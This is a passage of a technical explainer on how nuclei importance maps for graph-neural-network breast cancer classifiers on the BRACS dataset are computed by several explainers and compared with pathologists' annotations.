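# Scoring Nuclei Importance Maps Against Pathologists' Judgement in Cancer Subtyping

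## What a nuclei importance map is and what it is meant to explain

Computational pathology uses software to analyse digitised slides of human tissue. One common task is cancer subtyping, in which a trained model assigns an image of tissue to a diagnostic class, such as benign or malignant. The class alone doesn't show a pathologist what in the image led to it. A nuclei importance map is meant to show this by giving every cell nucleus in the image a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's prediction. A method called an explainer computes the scores after the model is trained. Researchers then display them as colours over the tissue, for example from blue for the least important nuclei to red for the most important.

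Nuclei importance maps are intended for pathologists, which raises the question of whether pathologists would also consider the highlighted nuclei relevant. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020) uses numerical scores to address this question for breast tissue. Interpreting those scores requires knowing what pathologists look for in a breast biopsy.

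### How a pathologist reads a breast biopsy

A laboratory cuts the biopsy into thin slices and stains them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours the nuclei dark blue, and eosin colours most of the remaining tissue pink. The pathologist studies the cytology, which is the appearance of the cells and above all their nuclei, and the architecture, which is how the cells fill and surround the ducts.

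In a healthy breast, the ducts are lined by an inner luminal layer and an outer myoepithelial layer of epithelial cells, and surrounded by supporting tissue called the stroma. *BRACS* (Brancati, Anniciello and colleagues, 2021) sorts breast tissue into benign, atypical and malignant groups. The benign group includes normal tissue, harmless changes such as cysts and fibroadenomas, and usual ductal hyperplasia (UDH), in which extra cells pile up inside a duct without looking abnormal. The atypical group contains two lesions that can signal a higher risk of later cancer. In flat epithelial atypia (FEA), the cells look mildly abnormal and have lost their usual orientation, while in atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), very uniform cells partly fill the ducts. The malignant group contains ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancerous cells fill the ducts but have not broken out of them, and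 invasive carcinoma, in which they have spread into the stroma and the myoepithelial layer has disappeared.

Treatment depends on these labels. Doctors monitor UDH, ADH leads to surgical removal or risk-reducing measures, and DCIS has traditionally counted as early cancer (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026, *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*).

Much of the evidence lies in the nuclei. Jaume, Pati and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, set out what they expect in each class under five headings, which they call concepts:

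| Concept | Benign | Atypical | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Small | Small to medium | Medium to large |
| Shape | Smooth | Mildly irregular | Irregular |
| Shape variation | Nuclei look alike | Nuclei look alike | Nuclei differ from one another |
| Spacing | Evenly crowded | Evenly spaced | Variable |
| Chromatin | Light | Dark | Vesicular (cleared in places, uneven in texture) |

Chromatin is the mixture of DNA and protein inside the nucleus, and its packing determines how the nucleus takes up the stain.

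The table is a simplification, and it is least accurate at the border between atypical and malignant. Pathologists grade DCIS largely by its nuclei. In low-grade DCIS, according to *Ductal carcinoma in situ of the breast*, the cells closely resemble one another and have only slightly enlarged nuclei with smooth outlines and fine chromatin. That description hardly fits the table's malignant column but does fit ADH, which shares both cell features and architecture with low-grade DCIS, as the review *Atypical ductal hyperplasia* points out. Pathologists separate the two mainly by extent, with ADH limited to about 2 mm, a threshold that *Third International Consensus Conference on lesions of uncertain malignant potential* describes as arbitrary. In contrast, Hernandez and colleagues note that the distinction between UDH and ADH is cytological. A score for each nucleus is therefore much better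 suited to explaining why a lesion is ADH and not UDH than why it is ADH and not DCIS. Pathologists often disagree about these lesions.

### The BRACS dataset

Jaume and colleagues trained and tested their model on BRACS (BReAst Carcinoma Subtyping), a collection of H&E images from a cancer institute in Naples. They used the version described in *Hierarchical Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (2021), which has 4,391 regions of interest (RoIs) from 325 slides. An RoI is a part of a slide that pathologists have chosen and labelled. Brancati and colleagues report that three pathologists labelled each RoI independently, then discussed those they disagreed on and reached a consensus.

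Jaume and colleagues merged the seven subtypes into the three broad classes, which gave 1,741 benign, 1,351 atypical and 1,299 malignant RoIs. They split the data by slide, so that no slide contributed to both training and testing. The training set has 3,163 RoIs, the validation set 602 and the test set 626.

An average RoI contains about 1,468 nuclei, with a standard deviation of 1,642. The count varies with the diagnosis, averaging 635 in atypical RoIs and 2,521 in malignant ones. The average RoI has 3.9 million pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, equivalent to a square about half a millimetre across. Many RoIs are therefore too small to apply the 2 mm rule within them.

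The public release of BRACS is somewhat larger, with 4,539 RoIs and 547 slides, so results from different years are not always based on the same set of images.

### From image to cell graph to diagnosis

The classifier works on a cell graph of the tissue rather than directly on the image. Each nucleus is a node in the graph, and edges join nearby nuclei.

Software first evens out differences in staining between slides. Hover-Net, a neural network, then locates and outlines the nuclei at 40× magnification. *ITC-RWKV* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses Hover-Net and describes how it works. One branch of the network separates nuclear pixels from the background. Another estimates the horizontal and vertical distance from each pixel to the centre of its nucleus, which helps split touching nuclei.

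To describe each nucleus numerically, Jaume and colleagues cut out a patch of 72 by 72 pixels around it, 18 micrometres on a side, and passed the patch through ResNet34, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network turns the patch into a list of numbers, to which they added the position of the nucleus within the RoI. None of the network's numbers has a name such as "size" or "chromatin", so researchers who want to know whether the important nuclei are large have to measure nuclear area separately. An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Explainable Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (Jaume, Pati and colleagues, 2020), had instead used 16 hand-crafted measurements of shape, texture and colour.

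The method next draws edges from each nucleus to its five nearest neighbours, then deletes any edge longer than 50 pixels (12.5 micrometres). The reasoning is that nearby cells are likely to interact, while an isolated cell should stay unconnected.

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the finished graph. Its basic operation updates the description of each nucleus by mixing in the descriptions of its neighbours. Let $h^{(l)}(v)$ be the list of numbers for nucleus $v$ at layer $l$, and let $N(v)$ be the set of its neighbours. One layer computes

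$$h^{(l+1)}(v) = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(h^{(l)}(v) + \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h^{(l)}(u)\right)$$

where MLP stands for a small neural network with two layers of its own. As a simplified example, suppose that one number describes each nucleus, that $v$ has the value 4, and that its two neighbours have the values 1 and 3. The neighbours average 2, so the MLP receives 4 + 2 = 6 and converts it into the new value for $v$.

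The GNN has three of these layers, each of which outputs 64 numbers per nucleus. After the third layer, the numbers for a nucleus also depend on other nuclei up to three edges away, a distance of at most 37.5 micrometres. The model then averages the numbers over all nuclei in the RoI, and a small network uses the average to predict one of the three classes.

In this design, a nucleus can matter because of its neighbours as well as its own appearance, so an importance map has to explain both. Because of the averaging, the number of nuclei, and with it the extent of the lesion, does not directly affect the prediction. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined how much a classifier can gain from arrangement alone, using baselines that keep the positions of nuclei and discard their appearance, on BRACS and other datasets. Across their benchmarks, simple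 baselines, which also included untrained networks, were comparable to state-of-the-art models in a considerable share of settings. A reader who inspects only the size and shape of highlighted nuclei could therefore miss part of what drives a prediction.

### How well the classifier performs

Jaume and colleagues' best model reached a weighted F1 score of 74.2% on the test RoIs. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct. The weighted score averages the class scores in proportion to class size. The model separated benign from malignant RoIs with 90.3% accuracy, atypical from malignant with 80.4%, and benign from atypical with 77.2%.

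More recent results on the three classes are not far above this. In *Decomposition Sampling for Efficient Region Annotations in Active Learning*, Qiu, Wilm and colleagues (2025) trained HACT-Net, which combines a cell graph with a graph of tissue regions, on a BRACS split of the same size and obtained a weighted F1 of 73.2%. In *ALICE*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on vast numbers of tissue images. Their own model reached 75.4% on BRACS RoIs with a linear classifier on top, and 76.3% with a nearest-neighbour method. These are balanced accuracies (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes), so they are only roughly comparable with an F1 score.

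Progress is clearer on the harder task of telling all seven subtypes apart, where Huang and colleagues reported a weighted F1 of 66.5%, against 56.6% for a cell-graph network and 61.5% for HACT-Net. Their model still uses Hover-Net to find nuclei but adds a foundation model for the surrounding tissue.

Classifying whole slides is a separate problem because the model must also find the lesion. *KHiM-Mamba* (2026) reports 81.7% accuracy for three-class whole-slide classification, but overall figures can hide poor results on atypical tissue. Hernandez and colleagues tested four foundation models on BRACS slides and found F1 scores of only 0.40 to 0.43 for the atypical class. The earlier RoI study by Jaume's group found a similar pattern, with F1 scores of 0.35 for atypical tissue, 0.95 for benign and 0.80 for malignant. An importance map for an atypical lesion may well explain an incorrect classification.

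### Why nuclei and not pixels

Explainers for image models usually produce a heatmap over pixels. Jaume and colleagues object that pixel heatmaps do not account for the biological units in tissue or how those units are distributed and interact. They add that models which process an image in small patches miss the wider surroundings of a tumour, and that the heatmaps tend to be blurry. They had argued in their earlier study that this blur prevents a reader from distinguishing the relevance of one cell from that of the cell beside it.

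*GrapHist* (Öğüt, Vincent-Cuaz et al., 2026) makes the related criticism that current vision models divide each patch into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, whose borders generally do not line up with cells.

The argument about biological units is the most persuasive. A pathologist can judge whether a highlighted nucleus is enlarged or irregular, and a researcher can measure it, but neither can do this with a pixel. The complaint about small patches is less convincing, since it concerns the classifier more than the map, and the GNN also mixes information over only a few dozen micrometres before it averages. Using nuclei also has drawbacks. If Hover-Net misses a nucleus, the map cannot score it. Features such as a broken duct wall or a partly filled duct are not nuclei, so a map can at best reflect them indirectly through the nuclei nearby.

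The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. Öğüt and colleagues found that their cell-graph model, with a quarter of the parameters, was competitive with vision models they had trained on the same data. By contrast, Hernandez and colleagues found that explicit measurements of nuclei and architecture could separate UDH from ADH but added nothing to the features of a foundation model. Such a model works from pixels and seems to capture that information already. The case for using nuclei is therefore mainly that people can inspect and name them.

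### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The distinction comes from research on language processing, but medical AI researchers have adopted it. For example, Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, applies it to forecasts of dementia. A map of a malignant RoI that highlights large, irregular nuclei would probably be plausible to a pathologist, whatever the model had in fact used. If a model recognises malignant RoIs by the immune cells gathered around the ducts, a map that highlights exactly those cells is faithful, even if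 a pathologist would have marked the tumour nuclei instead.

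## How importance scores for nuclei are computed

The faithfulness of a nuclei importance map depends first on how the explainer calculates it. Jaume and colleagues compared four explainers on their cell-graph model. All four start from the trained GNN, the cell graph of one RoI and the class the GNN predicted for that RoI. GNNExplainer blanks out nuclei until a small set remains that still supports the prediction. GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++ measure how sensitive the prediction is to the features inside the network. GraphLRP divides the prediction among the nuclei, working backwards one layer at a time.

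The GNN outputs three logits, which are raw class scores not yet converted into probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The explainers explain this prediction even when it is wrong, so comparing a misclassified RoI's map with a pathologist's marks would mix the classifier's error with the explainer's.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer searches for a small set of nuclei from which the model still makes the same prediction. It can't try every set, because an RoI with 1,468 nuclei has $2^{1468}$ of them. It therefore multiplies the features of each nucleus by a value between 0 and 1, rather than keeping or removing the nucleus entirely. For nucleus $i$, this value is the sigmoid $\sigma(M_i) = 1/(1+e^{-M_i})$, where $M_i$ is a number the explainer adjusts. A value near 1 leaves the features almost unchanged, and a value near 0 almost erases them. The final $\sigma(M_i)$ is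 the importance score.

The original GNNExplainer masked the edges of a graph, for tasks in which a network classifies single nodes. In their earlier study, Jaume and colleagues masked the nodes instead. Pathologists reason about cells more readily than about links between them, and the edges of a cell graph are set by a distance heuristic. A mask on nodes can also pick out several separate groups of nuclei, which suits a diagnosis for the whole RoI.

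To find good values for the mask, the explainer minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{keep}} + 0.005\sum_i \sigma(M_i) + 0.1\,\mathcal{H}(\sigma(M))$$

The second term is a size penalty, which rises with every nucleus that stays switched on and so pushes mask values towards 0. The third is an entropy penalty, which pushes each mask value towards either 0 or 1. For a nucleus with mask value $s$, the entropy is $-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$, which is 0.69 at $s = 0.5$ but 0.06 at 0.01 or 0.99.

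The first term, the distillation loss, keeps the masked prediction close to the original:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lambda L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{match}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathcal{H}(y^{(m)})}{\mathcal{H}(\hat y)}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction for the full graph and $y^{(m)}$ the prediction for the masked graph at step $m$. $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises a low probability for the class that the model originally predicted, and $L_{\text{match}}$ penalises differences across all the class outputs. The ratio $\lambda$ is the entropy of the masked graph's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the entropy of the full graph's. For example, if the full graph gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, its entropy is 0.80. If the masked graph gives 90%, 5% and 5%, its entropy is 0.39, so $\lambda$ is 0.49 and the two parts have about equal weight. If it gives 50%,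 30% and 20%, its entropy is 1.03 and $\lambda$ rises to 1.28, which puts more weight on keeping the class. The published formula has no upper limit on $\lambda$, so the weight on $L_{\text{match}}$ is negative here and that part of the loss rewards differences from the original outputs.

An optimiser adjusts the mask for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the masked graph's predicted class would change. The highlighted nuclei therefore always give the same predicted class as the full graph, so this agreement is not evidence in the explainer's favour.

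A nucleus that the model used can still get a low score if it is redundant. In an RoI with hundreds of similar tumour nuclei, a few may be enough for the prediction, and the size penalty then removes the others. The masks in the 2020 study discarded 88.5% of nuclei on average in the three-class task. A blanked nucleus stays in the graph and still counts whenever the model takes an average, so the GNN has to classify a kind of tissue that was absent from its training data.

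### GraphGrad-CAM

GraphGrad-CAM adapts Grad-CAM, a method for explaining image networks, to graphs. A GNN layer outputs 64 numbers for each nucleus, one per channel. GraphGrad-CAM first calculates how much each channel matters to the prediction, then scores each nucleus by how large its values are in the channels that matter.

Let $H^{(l)}_{n,k}$ be the value of channel $k$ for nucleus $n$ at layer $l$, let $|V|$ be the number of nuclei, and let $y_{\max}$ be the logit of the predicted class. The weight of channel $k$ is

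$$w^{(l)}_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{n}\frac{\partial y_{\max}}{\partial H^{(l)}_{n,k}}$$

The fraction inside the sum is a gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when that one value changes. The score of nucleus $v$ at layer $l$ is

$$L(l,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^{(l)}_k H^{(l)}_{v,k}\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The final importance is the average of $L(l,v)$ over all the layers, which makes the map smoother.

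An invented example with three nuclei and two channels is small enough to work through by hand. Nucleus B is connected to A and C, which are not connected to each other. The network has two layers, and the second adds the average of the neighbours' values to each nucleus's own values. This is the same step as in the GNN described earlier, but without the small neural network that would follow. The model then averages each channel over the three nuclei to get $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes a malignant logit of $3z_1 - 1.5z_2$.

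| Nucleus | Layer 1 features | Layer 2 features | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At layer 2, both channels average 2, so the logit is 6 − 3 = 3. Each nucleus contributes a third of the average, so the gradient is 3/3 = 1 for channel 1 and −1.5/3 = −0.5 for channel 2. These are also the channel weights, since all three nuclei have the same gradients. Nucleus A scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and B scores 2 − 1 = 1. C would score −1.5, but ReLU sets this to 0.

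At layer 1, the gradients differ between nuclei because a change in B affects B and both neighbours, while a change in A or C affects that nucleus and, half as strongly, B. For channel 1, the gradients are 1.5 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for C, which average 2. For channel 2, they are half as large and negative, averaging −1. A therefore scores 2 × 4 = 8, and B and C score below zero. Averaging the scores from the two layers gives 5.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

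In this example, GraphGrad-CAM gives nucleus C the same score as a nucleus with no effect, even though C lowers the malignant logit. B gets a positive score only because it is next to A, whose channel 1 value reached it in the second layer. Averaging the gradients also distorts the size of the scores. Multiplying A's own gradient of 1.5 by its value of 4 gives 6, its exact contribution in this simple network, but GraphGrad-CAM gives it 8 at that layer.

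### GraphGrad-CAM++

The extra step in GraphGrad-CAM++ comes from photographs. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, pointed out that Grad-CAM favours features that cover a large area. In their example, three channels respond to 15, 4 and 2 pixels of an 80-pixel map, so their weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller objects fade from the heatmap. Their remedy is to give each position its own weight. In the graph version, each nucleus takes the place of a position:

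$$w^{(l)}_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_n \alpha^{(l)}_{n,k}\frac{\partial y_{\max}}{\partial H^{(l)}_{n,k}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ depends on the second and third derivatives of the class score. In a network built from ReLU functions, those derivatives are zero, because the score changes along straight segments, and the formula for $\alpha$ would become zero divided by zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by passing the score through an exponential function first. If $g_{n,k}$ is the ordinary gradient, the result simplifies to

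$$\alpha_{n,k} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{n,k}\sum_m H_{m,k}}$$

For channel 1 at layer 2 of the example above, the gradient is 1 and the values add up to 6, so $\alpha$ is 1/8 for all three nuclei.

The three values are equal because the GNN averages over nuclei before it classifies, which gives every nucleus the same gradient at the last layer and hence the same $\alpha$. At that layer, the correction can change the balance between channels but cannot single out a nucleus. It can do so only in the earlier layers, where gradients depend on the neighbourhood. This probably explains why Jaume and colleagues found the maps from the two methods so similar. The difference was larger on the ImageNet photographs. When the network received only the image weighted by the heatmap, its confidence fell by an average of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM.

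The original method also discards negative gradients, a step missing from the published graph formula. In the example, discarding them would remove channel 2 and put the layer 2 scores in the ratio 4 : 2 : 0, so B would rise from 29% to 50% of A's score.

### GraphLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit of the predicted class as a quantity to share out. It starts at the output and passes this "relevance" back through the network, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. For an ordinary layer, the rule is

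$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{f_i\,|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k f_k\,|w_{kj}|}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $j$ in the later layer, $f_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the earlier one, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. Each earlier unit receives a share of $R_j$ in proportion to its activation and the strength of its connection.

GraphLRP applies the same rule to the step in which nuclei exchange information. It treats that step as a layer that connects each nucleus to itself with weight 1 and to each of its neighbours with weight $1/|N(v)|$, where $|N(v)|$ is the number of neighbours. For example, if a nucleus has the value 4 and its two neighbours have the values 1 and 3, their contributions are 4, 0.5 and 1.5. If the nucleus has a relevance of 12 after the step, it keeps 8 and passes 1 and 3 to its neighbours.

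Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, also applied LRP to tissue images, but their rule for the convolutional layers counts only inputs with a positive effect instead of using absolute weights. If a unit with relevance 6 has two inputs with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of +1 and −1, the rule with absolute weights gives them 4 and 2, while the rule of Hägele and colleagues gives them 6 and 0. With absolute weights, an input can thus receive positive relevance for suppressing the unit that it feeds. Because no share can be negative, relevance also tends to reach every nucleus with some activation.

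### Running the four explainers

In *HistoCartography*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2021) released all four explainers in one software library and timed them on RoIs from 1,000 by 1,000 to 5,000 by 5,000 pixels. GNNExplainer took 12 to 35 seconds per RoI because it optimises a new mask each time. Both gradient methods took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, and GraphLRP took 0.02 to 0.9 seconds. At 12 seconds each, GNNExplainer would need about two hours for the 626 test RoIs of BRACS, which is slow but manageable for research.

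GNNExplainer works with any kind of GNN. According to the histocartography documentation, the GraphLRP code works only with models built from the library's own components, because GraphLRP needs a propagation rule for each type of layer.

### How the maps differ on the same RoI

Jaume and colleagues displayed the four maps side by side for benign, atypical and malignant RoIs. GNNExplainer gave nearly binary maps, with a compact set of nuclei in red and the rest in blue. GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++ spread importance more gradually. GraphLRP kept most of the nuclei, although in one benign example it concentrated on a small area. The first three methods highlighted similar regions, mainly the epithelium, and gave little importance to stromal nuclei or to lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) outside the glands. These observations come from only a few RoIs, but they fit the formulas. GNNExplainer's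 entropy penalty pushes each nucleus's score towards 0 or 1, the mixing between neighbours blurs the gradient maps, and GraphLRP's shares are never negative.

Such tendencies can raise or lower a score regardless of whether the right nuclei are red. Suppose a pathologist marks 200 tumour nuclei in an RoI. A compact map with 40 red nuclei, all correct, finds only 20% of those marked. A broad map with 780 red nuclei might find 180 of the 200, or 90%, but only 23% of its red nuclei are correct. A measure that rewards coverage would favour the broad map and one that penalises false alarms would favour the compact map, but neither result would give much evidence about which map better describes the model.

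Selecting a fixed number of top-ranked nuclei removes this difference in extent, but ties can make the selection arbitrary. With a cutoff of 25, if GNNExplainer gives 100 nuclei a value close to 1, tiny numerical differences decide which 25 are selected. If it keeps only 10, the other 15 are nuclei that the mask had switched off. A gradient map has fewer ties at the top, though ReLU can leave many nuclei at exactly zero.

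Choosing 25 nuclei selects about 4% of those in an average atypical RoI but only 1% of those in an average malignant one. Jaume and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with 5, 10 and so on up to 50 nuclei. They also rescaled the scores within each graph so that the explainers could be compared. As a result, a red nucleus in one RoI may not have contributed as much as a red nucleus in another.

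### Averaging a pixel heatmap around each nucleus

Many pathology models classify image patches directly and have no nodes to score, so their explanations must be converted into a score for each nucleus before they can be compared at that level. The simplest way is to compute a pixel heatmap and average it around each nucleus.

Hägele and colleagues did this for networks that detect tumour in patches of skin, breast and lung tissue. They used LRP to give every pixel a relevance for the class "cancer". A pathologist had marked each cell with a point, and the team drew a circle around it with a radius of half the diameter of an average cancer cell. The score of cell $i$ was

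$$s_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{p\in C_i}\max(R_p, 0)$$

where $C_i$ is the set of pixels in the circle and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. If a circle held just four pixels with relevances of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4, the score would be 0.8/4 = 0.2. Without the removal of negative values, it would be 0.1.

Several preparatory choices affect the result. A colour image can have a separate relevance for each colour channel, and *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers* (2022) describes averaging these before setting negative values to zero. Larger images need many patches, whose heatmaps have to be joined. Hägele and colleagues scaled all the heatmaps by the highest value in any of them. Scaling each patch separately would have given every patch a bright peak, even those with hardly any evidence of cancer.

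This method assumes that one circle size suits all cells. In crowded tissue, a circle can include part of a neighbouring nucleus, and it can miss the edge of a large malignant nucleus. Following the outline of a segmented nucleus would solve both problems but would exclude the cytoplasm, where the team also saw high relevance. The method also needs a fine-grained heatmap. Ordinary Grad-CAM for images has only the resolution of the network's last feature map, so adjacent nuclei may receive almost the same value just because the resolution is too low to separate them.

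The averaging also leaves out relevance in the tissue between cells. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that surrounding tissue and the relative positions of cells can be decisive, and they assume in their evaluation that a good tumour detector takes all cancer cells into account. If a model recognised tumour from the stroma, this procedure would still produce nucleus scores, but they would reflect only the small part of the model's evidence that fell inside the circles.

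### Switching nuclei on and off with Sharp-LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of a model. It divides an image into regions, blacks out random combinations of them, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these results:

$$g(z) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is black, and the fitted weight $w_i$ is the region's importance. Altered images that remain similar to the original have more influence on the fit, and a penalty keeps the weights small. In an example with two regions and no penalty, the predicted probability of tumour is 0.9 with both visible, 0.4 without the first, 0.8 without the second and 0.3 without either. The weights are then 0.5 for the first region and 0.1 for the second.

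Standard LIME forms its regions from patches of similar colour, which may cut through nuclei or merge them. *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sharp-LIME, which treats each outlined nucleus as one region. It splits the background into nine squares, because a single large background region could gain a large weight just from its size. The outlines can come from existing annotations, a segmentation network or a user's own drawing. Generating an explanation with 200 altered images took about 10 seconds.

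The team tested the method on a network that detects tumour in patches of 224 by 224 pixels. Because the method uses random sampling, two runs can rank the regions differently, so they measured the agreement between three runs with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.18 for Sharp-LIME and 0.015 for standard LIME. For the single most important region, the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.62 for Sharp-LIME and 0.38 for standard LIME. Sharp-LIME is more stable, but 0.18 is still low, so a map from a single run is weak evidence about the order of individual nuclei. Averaging several runs would be a sensible precaution.

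The weights separated broad groups. Neoplastic (tumour) nuclei had an average weight of 0.022, significantly higher than for the other types of nuclei, while background squares averaged −0.018. In a network with random parameters, the weights were close to zero, which suggests the pattern came from training and not simply from the large number of tumour nuclei in the data.

Graziani and colleagues also asked five experts in digital pathology to compare the Sharp-LIME images with those from LIME and Grad-CAM. Three found Sharp-LIME the easiest to understand, and two said that the explanations increased their confidence in the model's decision. The team names the small number of experts as a limitation. The result concerns the maps' readability, which could improve simply because the coloured areas are shaped like nuclei. In these maps, blue marks evidence for tumour and red marks evidence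 against it.

Sharp-LIME removes a nucleus by blacking it out, but a black hole in the shape of a nucleus does not occur in stained tissue, so the network may respond to the hole itself rather than to the loss of the nucleus. The linear model also adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent two nuclei that matter only in combination. Using 200 altered images is reasonable for a small patch, which may contain a few dozen nuclei. An average BRACS RoI would have 1,468 nuclei and nine squares, which is far more weights than 200 results can determine, so much of the map would depend on the penalty.

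Removing parts of the input also works on cell graphs. *Visualization for Histopathology Images using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) scores a nucleus by how much the predicted class probability drops when the nucleus and all its direct neighbours are removed from the graph. Removing the neighbours too makes the drop clearer, but the score then reflects the whole neighbourhood, so adjacent nuclei with shared neighbours tend to have similar scores.

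### Attention weights over single cells

Some models compute a weight for each cell as part of making their prediction, so no separate explainer is necessary. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, cut out a patch of 27 by 27 pixels around each marked nucleus in images of colon tissue. Their network turned each patch into a list of numbers $h_k$ and combined the cells in a weighted average:

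$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_k)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)\}}$$

The network learns $V$ and $w$ during training, and $\tanh$ maps each value to between −1 and 1. The exponentials make the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Gated attention, a second version, multiplies the $\tanh$ values by another learned set of values between 0 and 1, which allows more complex relations between cells.

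For display, the team rescaled the weights so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. For example, three cells with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which become 1, 0.27 and 0. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would become 1, 0 and 0, so one cell would stand out on the map even though all three had almost equal weights.

The network's task was to decide whether an image contained any epithelial cells, and in an example image the highlighted cells largely matched the epithelial ones. Ilse and colleagues describe the weights as a proxy for each cell's score. They are only a proxy because the weight $a_k$ controls how much of $h_k$ enters the average but does not show which class $h_k$ supports. If a cell has a weight of 0.5 and its features shift the malignant logit by −2, it contributes −1 to that logit, but the map still shows it as important. *DTFD-MIL*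 (2022) examined attention over larger patches, and its heatmaps had strongly highlighted regions even in slides without tumour. Using attention as a nuclei importance map thus assumes that the model gives high weight mainly to cells that support the predicted class.

Ilse and colleagues' design also treats cells as independent. Graph models with attention drop that assumption. In these models, $h_k$ already contains information from nearby nuclei, so a high weight may reflect a nucleus's neighbours more than its own appearance. The 2020 study that removed neighbourhoods used attention scores directly wherever its model had them.

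*Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* (2026) applies this idea to foundation models, which process whole patches and have no separate representation of each cell. It distils such a model into a cell graph by training a graph network to reproduce what the larger model has learned. Each nucleus has 51 features, including 37 measurements of its form and 6 numbers for its predicted type. The importance of a nucleus comes from the graph network's attention or, in one variant, from the scores that determine which nuclei the network keeps when it condenses the graph. Both kinds of score describe the graph network, so they explain the foundation model only to the extent that the two models work alike. Some nuclei receive no score because the method discards those near the border of a patch and rejects patches with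 fewer than five remaining cells.

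## How pathologists' judgement is collected and how far pathologists agree

To score a nuclei importance map for plausibility, researchers need a reference annotation, meaning marks, labels or rankings that pathologists have made for the same kind of tissue. Researchers have collected these annotations in several ways, and a high score against one kind can mean something quite different from a high score against another. Pathologists also disagree with each other, which limits how much any such score can show.

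### Four things to ask of a pathologist

One option is to ask annotators to label every nucleus by type, such as tumour cell, fibroblast or lymphocyte. *NuCLS* (Amgad, Atteya and colleagues, 2022) did this for breast cancer and collected 222,396 annotations on slides from 125 patients. Seven pathologists took part, but 32 medical students and other non-pathologists made most of the annotations. Software suggested an outline and a type for each nucleus. Annotators accepted a good outline with one click and otherwise drew a box around the nucleus. The non-pathologists were reliable for common, distinctive types of nucleus and much less reliable for rare ones.

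Because type labels don't depend on any particular classifier, they can be reused, but they also don't record which nuclei mattered to the diagnosis. A nucleus labelled "tumour" may not be one that decided it. For example, DCIS and invasive carcinoma both contain tumour nuclei, and pathologists tell them apart partly by checking whether myoepithelial cells, which are not cancerous, still surround the duct. If the reference counts only tumour nuclei as relevant, a map that highlights the myoepithelial cells gets a low score even though pathologists use those cells to make the diagnosis.

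A more direct method is to ask pathologists to mark the nuclei that led to their diagnosis. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears*, which studies a cancer of plasma cells in bone marrow. They told two pathologists which chromosome abnormality was in question and asked them to identify the cells whose appearance counted most for or against it. They did not ask the pathologists to guess which cells the model had used, so the marks reflect only medical relevance.

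Such marks are the closest match to an importance map, but they take a lot of work to collect. Gao and colleagues' patients had a median of 243 cells each, and an average malignant RoI in BRACS has about ten times as many. A pathologist may also stop marking after seeing enough, so an unmarked nucleus could be irrelevant or just similar to those already marked. Like importance maps, such marks can't fully capture tissue architecture.

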